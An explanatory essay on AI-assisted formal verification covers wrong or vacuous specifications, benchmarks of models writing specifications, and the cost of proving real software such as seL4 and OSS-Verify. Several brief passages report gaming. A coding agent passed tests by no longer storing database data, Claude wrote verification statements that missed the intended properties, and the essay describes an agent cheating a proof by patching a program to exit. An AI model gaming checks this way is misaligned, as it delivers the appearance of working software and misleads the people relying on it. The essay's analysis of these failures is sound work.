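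Bastounis and colleagues are right that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. Their objection matters to people who want more from the paper than the final result. A mathematician who needs the four-derivative bound for other work can't rely on the Lean check, because Lean verified only the five-derivative version. Students who learn the method from the written proof may also learn a mistake that the Lean check didn't cover.

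### Ways to catch a wrong statement

The simplest protection is for someone other than the prover to fix the statement in advance. People had agreed on Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Claude proved it, so nobody could adapt it to suit the proof. Lean uses the same approach in a public benchmark of hard formalisation problems. Reviewers examine each problem before adding it, and Comparator then checks submitted solutions against the approved statement. When there is no agreed statement, the producer can at least make the new ones easy to find. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that an earlier OpenAI release of ten results listed the twelve main formal statements in a single file, so a reader could check those instead of 249 pages. The file labelled them "agent-reviewed".

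Fixing a statement early doesn't guarantee that it captures the problem experts care about. The official wording of the Navier–Stokes problem dates from 2000 and lets a solver add an external force to the fluid. OpenAI's Lean theorem uses this option and matches the official problem. But Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of a fluid without such a force. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't work without one. "The most important problem is unsolved," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett.

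One can also check a definition by proving consequences it should have. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, and no other simple group has that number. If Lean can prove that the group in Tau Ceti's definition is simple and has 7,920 elements, the definition must be right, and nobody has to read it. The number of elements isn't always enough to identify a simple group, since two different ones have 20,160. For a theorem, one can also remove each condition in turn and see whether the statement becomes false, as Artificial Wasteland did for the Riemann hypothesis. If removing a condition makes no difference, as with the one about s = 1, a reader can find out why.

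Software can do some of this checking in bulk. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu's *ProofGate* lists the axioms behind each proof, searches for forbidden tactics, tries to find counterexamples to the statement, and scores how closely the formal statement matches the original wording. The search for counterexamples could catch Buzzard's false version of Fermat's theorem, but not the version with the wrong exponent, because that one is true.

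Yang and colleagues ran the kernel-level audit on 635 published proofs that two AI systems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, wrote for competition problems. None had a gap, and all but eleven, which relied on Lean's compiler, passed the strictest test. The trouble was in the statements, and the matching score flagged 15.2 per cent of those in one of DeepSeek's problem sets.

In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of statements were wrong, about one in 12 accepted claims from a very unreliable producer was false. At 15.2 per cent, more than half would be false if every mismatch let a false claim through, but many mismatches are probably less serious.

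The score is a rough guide. It comes from a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Changing "every exponent" to "some exponent" barely changes the text but makes it the wrong theorem. Yang and colleagues report that their rate is within 1.2 percentage points of one based on expert judgements, but two methods can flag the same share of statements without flagging the same ones.

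Current general models can both score a mismatch and explain it. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two doubtful passages in the Navier–Stokes proof, it located the relevant Lean code and described the difference in just over three minutes per passage. They took much longer to check its answers by hand.

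## Whether a specification captures what a program should do

A program's specification can fail to match what people wanted, just as a formal theorem can. Programs are often the harder case, because most serve one company or project and nobody has stated exactly what they should do.

Even the short specification for sorting takes care. If it lacks the permutation clause, an empty list passes, and several weaker clauses look reasonable but also let useless programs through:

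| Required besides order | A program that meets the specification | Its output for 20, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Return an empty list | (empty) |
| Same length as the input | Return a list of zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Same length, and only values from the input | Repeat the smallest value | 10, 10, 10 |
| Same length, and the same set of values | List each value once, then repeat the largest | 10, 20, 20 |
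| Permutation of the input | Any program that sorts | 10, 10, 20 |

A verifier would accept a valid proof for every row. The program in the fourth row is the hardest to recognize as wrong because it correctly sorts every list without repeated values.

### What the lean-zip theorem leaves open

The main theorem about lean-zip, Claude's Lean version of the zlib compression library, is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged also satisfy this theorem, but they would be useless because the compressed files would be no smaller and other zlib programs couldn't read them.

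To rule this out, one needs theorems about the file format. Let S(c, d) mean that, according to the published standard, the compressed file c stands for the data d. Then one can try to prove two things:

- For all data d, S(compress(d), d).
- For all c and d, if S(c, d), then decompress(c) = d.

Together these imply the round-trip theorem, since compress(d) can take the place of c in the second. The reverse doesn't hold, as the do-nothing functions show.

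Someone first has to write S by formalising the standard. Senjak (2018) did this in Coq for Deflate, the compression method zlib uses. The formalised standard was the main contribution, and the proof that decompression reverses compression was a separate result. The standard leaves some questions open, so whoever writes S has to make choices. *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* describes gaps that a programmer found by writing a decompressor from the document alone. The only evidence of conformity that de Moura gives for lean-zip comes from zlib's tests.

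A program can conform to the Deflate format without compressing anything, because the format allows data to be stored unchanged. It is also impossible to prove that a reversible method makes every file smaller, because there are 2^n files of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones. Developers therefore have to measure compression and speed on sample files. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how agents made lean-zip faster. The proof ruled out changes that broke the round trip, and benchmarks showed which of the others helped. On a 212-megabyte test set, a compression program written in Rust took 5.77 seconds. Lean-zip eventually needed only 4.57, though it used more memory.

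Parts of lean-zip had no theorems. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent ran the library more than 105 million times on random and malformed inputs. It found no memory errors in the library's own code. But a 156-byte ZIP file whose contents were listed as several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had specified that the part that reads ZIP archives should compare the listed size with the size of the file.

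A more detailed specification can have similar gaps. The programmer behind ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format. It uses a table of states, each of which stands for a symbol and gives a rule for finding the next state: read a certain number of bits and add them to a base value. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of the function that builds the table:

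1. The table has the right size.
2. Each symbol has the number of states that its frequency calls for.
3. The rule in every state leads to a valid state.
4. For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

In a small example with 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, five of the states belong to the symbol B. They lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15, and these ranges cover each state exactly once. A fast decoder relies on such facts, but in most languages they appear only in comments, if they are written down at all.

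But all four properties would still hold if someone shuffled the rows of the table, because none of them depends on row order, and the decompressor would then turn valid files into garbage. The theorem also applies only if the function returns a table, so a function that always reported failure would satisfy it. The programmer used the standard's three sample tables as ordinary tests, which would catch both mistakes.

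### Vacuous specifications

A *vacuous specification* is one so weak or contradictory that a useless program satisfies it. Most specifications combine a precondition P, which describes the inputs the program has to handle, with a postcondition Q, which describes the result. A program f is correct if

for every input x, if P(x), then Q(x, f(x)).

If no input satisfies the precondition P, there is nothing to check, so every program meets the specification. Suppose a function calculates a discount, and its precondition requires the order to be above £50 and below £40, perhaps because someone changed one limit and forgot the other. One could then prove that the function returns the right discount, that it always returns 17, and that it always returns 18.

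*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to translate the deliberately false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" into Lean. The correct value of 3^(x+2) is 9 × 5, or 45. The system made x a natural number, and because no natural-number power of 3 equals 5, the false step became provable.

Verifying the code that calls a function gives some protection against a contradictory precondition, because the proof has to show that the precondition holds, which is impossible. Unverified callers don't have to prove anything, so it is worth finding at least one input that satisfies the precondition.

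Finding one such input doesn't show that the precondition is broad enough. Suppose a function should compute the average of a list, but its precondition requires the list to have exactly one entry. The function can then just return that entry. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, guard against this by comparing each specification with a correct one. The precondition must admit every input that the correct one admits, and the postcondition must guarantee everything that the correct one guarantees. Their benchmark has 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python, and models have to rely on their own specifications throughout. They tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and found that the specifications were still a major bottleneck.

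### How well models write specifications

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of failure. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list.

- *Rejected proof.* The verifier doesn't accept the program.
- *Missing link.* The verifier accepts the program, and a separate file defines what a correct maximum is, but the program's postcondition doesn't refer to that definition.
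- *Wrong specification.* The postcondition does refer to the definition, but the definition only requires a result of at least 0. For the list 5, 3, 7, a program that returns 0 satisfies it.

To see how common missing links are, Vempaty and colleagues used the prompts of an earlier project to have Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, with ten attempts at each. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the attempts, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9 per cent had one that referred to a separate definition. For the programs without a postcondition, Dafny had proved little more than that they terminate and stay within their arrays.

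These figures probably reflect the prompt more than the model, because the example in the prompt had no postcondition either. Vempaty and colleagues also warn that a missing link doesn't make a specification vacuous, since a postcondition can state the requirement directly, as a few did. Still, anyone who saw only the 99.1 per cent figure would have badly overestimated what the verifier had established.

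Their own system, built on the same model, doesn't allow missing links. Even so, 124 of its 1,080 verified programs for one set of Rust tasks failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 for another. Wrong specifications may explain many of these failures, but errors in the tests or in translating the programs from Dafny could also have caused them.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. Each model had one attempt at each task. In the proof column, the model received a correct specification and program and had to write only the proof. In the last column, it started from an ordinary description of the problem and had to write all three.

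| Model | Specification | Program | Proof | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 97.5% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.6% | 94.1% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.2% | 95.4% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.3% | 93.8% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.9% | 83.9% | 6.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 53.1% | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.1% | 92.0% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
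| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.7% | 82.2% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 3.7% | 43.3% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.4% | 82.5% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

The last column understates how well the models do in practice, because agents normally see the verifier's error messages and try again. With ten rounds of repair, GPT-5.5 proved 48.5 per cent of a sample of 200 programs. If success at the three tasks were independent, its scores in the table would give a total of 57.2% × 97.5% × 13.8%, or 7.7 per cent, which is close to the actual 6.8. With the 48.5 per cent proof rate, the same calculation gives about 27 per cent. But even perfect proofs couldn't raise the total much above 57 per cent unless the specifications also improved.

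AI systems have quickly become better at writing proofs, as EUREKA's perfect score on AlgoVeri shows, but that benchmark supplied the specifications. Vempaty and colleagues' results give a better idea of what remains difficult. On an earlier version of VeriContest's LeetCode problems, their system produced 1,316 programs that were verified and passed their tests. Only 535 of them also passed VeriContest's full set of checks, which compare the specification with a correct one.

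Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tried to measure this skill by itself. Six models wrote Rocq specifications for the HumanEval tasks. One task is to sort the entries at every third position of a list and leave the rest where they are, so that 30, 1, 2, 10, 3, 4, 20 becomes 10, 1, 2, 20, 3, 4, 30. To test each specification, a model tried to prove that the specification accepted known correct outputs. The model also tried to prove that it accepted wrong outputs, and if such a proof succeeded, the specification was too loose.

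Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, with 28.0 per cent of its specifications passing. GPT-5 scored 15.2 per cent, Claude 4.5 Opus 14.6, GPT-4o 4.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 1.2. But when experts wrote the specifications, Gemini could prove only 30.5 per cent of the time that they accepted all the correct outputs. The test therefore measured, in large part, the ability to find proofs. It also found no specification that accepted a wrong output as well as all the correct ones. Such specifications may be rare for small tasks, or Gemini may have failed to find the proofs that would have exposed them.

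### Specifications for real software

The tasks in these benchmarks are short and clearly described. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 reports of real faults in Python projects. One report describes a plotting library that cuts off part of a histogram. The specification for the fix must require that every point lies inside the plot's bounding box and that each side of the box touches a point. Without the second condition, a box a million times too large would satisfy the specification.

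The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 fixed the fault, as judged by hidden tests. The ranges cover three different verifiers.

| What the model had besides the report | Faults fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct specification helped a lot, but a specification the model wrote itself didn't. Part of the benefit came from extra information, because the AI agents that wrote the correct specifications had seen the human fix and the tests and could settle questions that the report left vague. An ordinary-language version of the specifications worked even better, at 97.8 per cent.

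The advantage of formal specifications appeared under stricter checks. AI auditors searched for inputs on which the model's patches behaved differently from the human fix. The differences they found lowered the score for the ordinary-language version from 97.8 to 80.0 per cent, and the score without any help from 85.0 to 58.2. With a formal specification, the patch had to match a program that a verifier had proved correct, and this requirement lowered the average score by only 0.9 points.

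Other auditors examined specifications that the model wrote from the report alone. They passed between 46.0 and 61.4 per cent, depending on the verifier. By far the most common fault, found in 42.5 per cent of specifications, was covering only part of what the report required. These specifications typically described some functions correctly but left out others that the fix also had to change. The auditors were language models too, so these rates are estimates.

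### Whether writing a specification makes people more careful

Some proof engineers conclude that formal code can be as careless as any other. Tolmach and Klaus agree with much of this, though their company, Runtime Verification, sells formal verification and benefits if customers think they need experts. They mention a team that asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original paper on the algorithm. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In the same team's benchmark, leading AI models scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the real code.

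In response to this kind of worry, Kleppmann says that writing a specification is at least far easier than writing a proof by hand. De Moura adds that it is easier than writing the optimised program, and that trying to prove a specification forces assumptions into the open. If the code and its tests share a wrong assumption, the tests will miss it, but the proof can't be completed. For example, Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny at Anthropic had Claude formalise one of the company's software kits, which led to 16 proposed fixes. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, written by a blockchain's developers, describes bugs that formal verification found after leading models had missed them.

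But in SWE-Proof, writing and verifying a specification didn't help the model fix more faults. The two kinds of evidence are compatible. A proof gets stuck when an assumption conflicts with the specification, but not when the specification omits a requirement, and omissions were the model's main problem.

Specifications are also less clearly the easier part than de Moura suggests. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program has 33. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for a messy real-world application, the specification is often longer and harder to write than the program. How the two compare depends largely on the task. The specification for sorting is two lines long no matter how elaborate the sorting program is, but a payroll program consists mostly of rules about pay, and its specification has to contain the same rules.

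### Testing a specification

The builders of these benchmarks had to check their own specifications, and other programmers can use the same methods. The simplest is to test a specification on outputs already known to be correct or wrong. The specification is too strict if it rejects a correct output and too loose if it accepts a wrong one.

Xie and colleagues tested the specification for each problem on an average of 246 correct and 2,255 wrong outputs. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is missing. The original specification accepted −9 and −8 as an answer, because it didn't require each position to be either −1 or at least 0. The tests exposed 60 incomplete postconditions like this one, in a collection that experts had already reviewed.

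One can also test a specification by deliberately introducing an error into the program and checking whether the program still meets the specification. Suppose a specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the result is at least as large as every entry. A program that adds 1 to the right answer also meets it, so the specification must also require that the result occur in the list. For a program that fixes a known fault, the obvious test is the old version, and Ma and colleagues required every specification to rule it out.

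Both outcomes of such a test can mislead. A changed program may pass because the change was harmless, such as replacing "greater than" with "at least" where ties make no difference. The verifier may also reject a changed program only because the old proof no longer fits it.

De Moura recommends using a simple, slow program as the specification. A slow program for sorting a list, for example, could repeatedly take out the smallest remaining entry. An AI system then writes a fast program and proves that it always gives the same result, so there is no separate permutation clause to forget. However, the fast program will reproduce any mistakes or arbitrary choices in the slow one. If two routes are equally short and the slow program returns the northern one, a fast program that returns the southern one counts as wrong. When no proof can connect two programs, perhaps because they are in different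 languages, one can at least run both on the same inputs and compare the results. Ma and colleagues did this with 100,000 or more inputs for each fault.

People still need to read the specification, because tests only cover what the testers thought of. AI reviewers can help but aren't reliable enough to replace human readers. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI reviewers missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications for Verus.

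### What specifications leave out

People often leave requirements out of a specification because they seem too obvious to mention. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed every test. A proof wouldn't have caught this either, unless someone had specified that the database must keep what users put into it.

Specifications of what a program returns usually leave out how long it takes and what it reveals while running. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave out details such as memory layout and run-time errors, because their specifications should apply to any implementation. But such an omission can leave a security hole, as in de Moura's example of the cryptographic library. Suppose a program checks passwords one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one. It accepts the right password and rejects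 all others, so it meets the obvious specification. But an attacker who measures the delay can tell how many leading characters were right. For a password of eight lower-case letters, the attacker then needs at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses instead of up to 26^8, or about 209 billion.

An ordinary postcondition can't rule out a timing leak, because it describes a single run of the program and the leak shows up only by comparing two runs. The specification has to require that, for any two passwords of the same length and any guess that matches neither, the program takes the same time with either password. A similar condition can stop a program from revealing secrets in its output or log files. It requires that an outsider be unable to tell apart two runs that differ only in the secret.

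*Logic errors* are mistakes in the rules a program follows, rather than in how it follows them. Suppose a shop's specification requires that no refund exceed the price of the item. A customer who paid £100 for an item asks for two refunds of £100 and receives both. The program has met its specification, which limits each refund but not the total refunded for an item.

An AI system that writes both a program and its specification can make the same mistake in each. Imandra's *Using Claude & CodeLogician to formally verify a Stripe Payment Flow* reports that Claude put a bug into payment code and also wrote statements for verification that didn't express the intended properties. The software that caught the bug, which Imandra sells, split the program's behaviour into 84 cases, where Claude would have written about ten tests. Someone who knows the business can check such a list for wrong results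 without being able to read the specification.

### Who decides what counts as correct

Sometimes people disagree about what the result should be. De Moura points out that the specification of a voting system or a medical device expresses values as well as logic. Suppose three parties win 60, 28 and 12 per cent of the vote and there are five seats to fill. Countries use different rules for this:

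- Under the *largest remainder* method, each 20 per cent of the vote earns a seat, which gives the parties three, one and none. The last seat goes to the party with the most votes left over, which is the smallest party with its 12 per cent. The result is 3, 1, 1.
- Under the *D'Hondt* method, one divides each party's vote by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the five largest numbers win seats. These are 60, 30, 28, 20 and 15, and all but the 28 belong to the largest party. The result is 4, 1, 0.

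A program for either method could come with a valid proof, but the proof wouldn't address a voter's objection that the other method is fairer. De Moura argues for making specifications formal and public so that people can at least see what somebody has decided, which is much harder when the decision is only in code. He expects AI systems to explain specifications in plain language to people who can't read them. Those explanations would need checking too, since a model that misreads a specification will also explain it wrongly.

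## What it costs to prove real software correct

A good specification is of little use if proving that the program meets it takes too much work, as it did for almost everyone until recently. Two projects from the 2000s, the operating-system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert, became the standard examples of what verification could achieve and how much work it took.

### seL4 and CompCert

A kernel controls a computer's memory and processor, so an error in it can make every other program fail. seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel that contains only the few functions that need this control. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in Isabelle that seL4's 8,700 lines of C behave as an abstract specification requires, assuming that the compiler, some assembly code and the hardware are correct. The proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every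 line of C.

The seL4 kernel took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) still uses this comparison as its benchmark. About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries, and Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take only six person-years. The work exposed 144 defects in the C code, and the team made another 54 changes just to help with the proof.

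Xavier Leroy's CompCert translates C into assembly code. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) describes a proof in Rocq that if the compiler produces any output, that output behaves as the source program allows. The project took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. The compiler made up 14 per cent of those lines and the proof 76 per cent, an average of between five and six lines of proof for each line of compiler.

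At seL4's rate, one person-year of proof covers about 435 lines of C, so verifying Linux's roughly 40 million lines would take some 92,000 person-years. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that verifying existing code also requires an exact mathematical description of its programming language, which old languages such as COBOL may lack. Even once a program is verified, people may not adopt it.

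### Why a small change can break a large proof

A proof of a program depends on details of the code, and the parts of the proof depend on one another. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a small C function that counts the entries in a list by adding 1 to a counter for each. The obvious specification requires the function to return the list's length. But the proof fails at the addition, because an ordinary C counter can't go past 2,147,483,647. One fix is to require a list short enough for the counter. Then the proof of every function that calls this one must show that the list it passes is short enough, which may require a new condition on the calling function's own inputs.

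This dependence can also limit how many proofs have to be redone. If a programmer rewrites the function and it still meets the same specification, only the function's own proof has to change, because proofs elsewhere rely only on the specification.

Klein and colleagues once added a system call to seL4 that carried out a short series of existing ones. It took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Later they added "reply capabilities", single-use permissions to answer a message. This change affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to verify. The kernel now created and deleted permissions in places where it hadn't before, so some facts that the team had relied on throughout the kernel's proofs were no longer true.

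### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that develops AI for program verification, published proofs about far more software than any earlier project had. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that verification no longer takes years of expert effort. The project, which Lim and colleagues call OSS-Verify, also used existing tests to avoid the work of writing specifications.

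*Fuzz testing* means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source projects. Each project supplies a *fuzz harness*, a short piece of code that takes the random input and passes it to the library. Lim and colleagues describe how OSS-Verify turns a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that make the program crash if it accesses memory it shouldn't.
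2. Software combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the formal statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude has to prove that one.

The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes, however the modelled operating system responds. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Some harnesses test for more than crashes. For example, a harness may compress data, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. For a harness like that, the theorem also proves that decompression returns the original data.

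An agent could cheat in step 4 by patching the program to exit immediately, since a program that does nothing doesn't crash. OSS-Verify therefore penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for an audit.

Claude completed proofs for 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs in the process. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing rarely tests. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and says that Claude also prepared the fixes.

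The same report describes two experiments with stronger specifications than "never crashes". In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for the format. Its earlier work on lean-zip had left the original C code unproved. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and according to OpenNET, the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

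### How long the proofs are

OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts them at a billion. The lower figure fits the other numbers better, since 239 proofs at the typical length of about 600,000 lines would total 143 million. At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years, but no human team would have written proofs this long.

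Correctness proofs for real software can be very long. The proof for cJSON, a small library that handles JSON data, has about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C. That is more than ten times the length of Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* gives as about 60,000 lines.

| Project | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | What the proof establishes |
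|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 5,900 (in Rocq) | 32,000 | 5 | Compiled programs behave as their source code allows |
| seL4 | 8,700 (in C) | 200,000 | 23 | The C code meets a full specification |
| cJSON | 391 (in C) | 630,000 | 1,600 | One compiled fuzz test never crashes |

By this measure cJSON needed 70 times as much proof per line as seL4, but the two figures measure different things. Lim and colleagues find 4,002 lines in cJSON's core, so the 391 lines are presumably the part that the fuzz test can reach. Dividing by 4,002 instead would lower the ratio to about 157 lines of proof per line of code, but would include a lot of code that the theorem doesn't cover.

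The cJSON proof is also about machine code, whereas Klein and colleagues verified only the C code and trusted the compiler. A typical program in OSS-Verify has 18,000 machine instructions, with about 33 lines of proof for each. If the cJSON program is of typical size, it has 46 instructions for every counted line of C. Claude also had to deal with the many instructions that come from the compiler's extra checks and from the parts of the standard C library that the compiler copies into the program.

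The proofs also differ in who wrote them. People keep proofs short because they have to write and later repair every line. An agent has less reason to, and the rewrite that cut the Riemann proof by more than 99 per cent shows how much of an AI-generated proof can be unnecessary. seL4's proof also establishes much more than the other one does. A kernel that ignored every request would never crash, but it wouldn't meet seL4's specification.

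### What it costs to write a proof now

The price of a proof written by an agent depends mainly on *tokens*, the short pieces of text that AI companies charge for. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, 20 per cent less than Opus 5. If a line of Rocq takes 15 tokens, writing 600,000 lines costs $180 with Opus 5.5, compared with $225 with Opus 5.

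That would be the total cost only if the agent got every line right the first time and never read anything. If it discards 19 lines for every one it keeps, the output costs $3,600 with the newer model. It also has to reread its own files repeatedly. Anthropic charges less for text that the model has recently read, and it lowered this price from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens, a bigger cut than for output. The company estimates that typical workloads cost about 40 per cent less on the newer model than on Opus 5, partly because it needs fewer tokens. Proofs of this length aren't a typical workload, though, and Lim and colleagues still list the token cost of proofs among the things that most need to come down.

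Human labour has fallen further. Galois, a verification company, was enthusiastic about Claude's proofs in an earlier account, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, but found that Claude still needed a human "project manager". Paraskevopoulou, who had Claude adapt a compiler proof, reports that the new proof took 94.5 hours and came to about 6,000 lines, compared with 4,200 for the original. Claude therefore wrote more than 60 lines of finished proof an hour, compared with about five for a person at seL4's rate, though Claude had a close example to follow.

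Other groups report similar savings. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, by a group of blockchain developers, reports that one Rocq proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, and predicts that AI could now do more than 95 per cent of that work. Theorem used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean and to verify the translation. This took about two person-days, and Theorem estimates that it would have taken 2.75 person-years without AI. In both comparisons, one of the two figures is an estimate, and Theorem sells this kind of work. A textbook is also tidier than most software. But even if Theorem's estimate were ten times too high, AI would still have cut the labour about 35-fold.

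### Checking and storing proofs

Checking proofs was a small part of the work in projects like seL4, and it still takes little effort. Several programs checked the Riemann proof on large computers, taking between a few minutes and a few hours. OSS-Verify's proofs are easier to handle in one respect, because each is about a separate program. Someone who uses only zlib can check that library's proofs and ignore the rest.

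Outsiders need the proof files to check the proofs themselves. Lim and colleagues count published proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries. For the rest, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's and Theorem's report that the kernel accepted the proofs, so they lose the main advantage of a certificate.

Proof text is cheap to store. At 50 characters a line, 180 million lines take up about nine gigabytes. Complete proof terms are much larger. The export of the Riemann proof was 61.6 gigabytes for 17 million lines, and at that rate 180 million lines would need about 650 gigabytes. This is only a rough estimate, because Rocq stores proofs differently. Much of that space may be avoidable, since many programs contain the same standard functions. OSS-Verify doesn't yet reuse proofs about code that several libraries share, but Lim and colleagues suggest adding this.

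### What a stronger theorem would cost

OSS-Verify could cover so many libraries partly because it proved relatively little about each. A fuzz harness usually makes one fixed series of calls to a library, and other programs may use it differently.

Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The read function should never go past the end of the data, but it mistakenly limits each request to the total length of the stream instead of the length that remains. The fuzz harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. The harness never crashes, so the theorem can be proved. But a program that asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream reads 16 bytes past the end.

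The researchers propose *verification harnesses*, which treat the input as a list of instructions to open, read or close, in any order and number. The harness skips instructions that the library's rules forbid, such as reading before opening. A proof that the harness never crashes therefore applies to every program that follows the rules. AI agents wrote such harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries. On average these call 89.3 per cent of a library's public functions, compared with 22.1 per cent for the fuzz harnesses. For cJSON the figure rose from 6.5 to 100 per cent. The researchers also found new bugs when they used the new harnesses for ordinary testing.

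The proofs will be harder, because the prover can no longer follow the program through one fixed series of calls. To cover any series, it needs an invariant that holds between calls, and a proof that every function preserves it. In the example, the invariant is that the current position never goes past the end of the data, and the faulty function breaks it. In a real library, the invariant may have to describe complicated structures in memory, and the prover has to state it in terms of machine code. Lim and colleagues have published the harnesses as challenges for others to prove, so nobody can yet say how much work it takes to prove a theorem about a whole library.

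People also have to review these harnesses, since a mistake in one changes what the theorem means. For most libraries a light inspection was enough, and the researchers never had to rewrite a harness. But they left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which encrypt internet traffic and are among the software where a proof would be most valuable. Each has more than 2,000 public functions, so its harness would have been too large for a person to review properly.

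Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal also required a lot of reading. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent wrote the specifications with human guidance and a team of other agents then worked on the proofs alone. They proved that the protocol has several security properties in the unmodified machine code of Signal's encryption library. One is *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.

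Someone has to read the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that the theorems depend on, but not the roughly 6.5 million lines of Lean proof that the agents wrote. At 100 lines an hour, one careful reader would need 260 hours, or more than six working weeks. Other projects can reuse the processor model, so the next one of this kind should require less reading. Tolmach and Klaus agree that as proofs take less effort to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models.

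### Keeping proofs up to date

Software changes constantly, so a proof is much less useful if redoing it takes too much work. Proofs about machine code are especially easy to invalidate because each applies to one exact program, and a new version of the compiler can produce different instructions from the same source code. A proof about the source code still holds when the compiler changes, but the user has to trust the new compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, considers the machine-code approach worthwhile because it removes the need to trust a compiler and works for any programming language. Leip's team proved the behaviour of a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most servers and many personal computers. Although x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, far more people use it.

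OSS-Verify offers some evidence that agents can keep up with code changes. Every time Claude patched a library, it had to prove a new theorem about a new program, and it did this for hundreds of bugs. Even a change to the 64-megabyte limit means generating the theorem statement and proving it again. But Claude wrote these patches itself and could choose ones that made the proof easier. A maintainer who adds a feature has other priorities, and the change may be more like seL4's reply capabilities than a bug fix. Lim and colleagues hope that agents will one day repair a library's proofs whenever its code changes.

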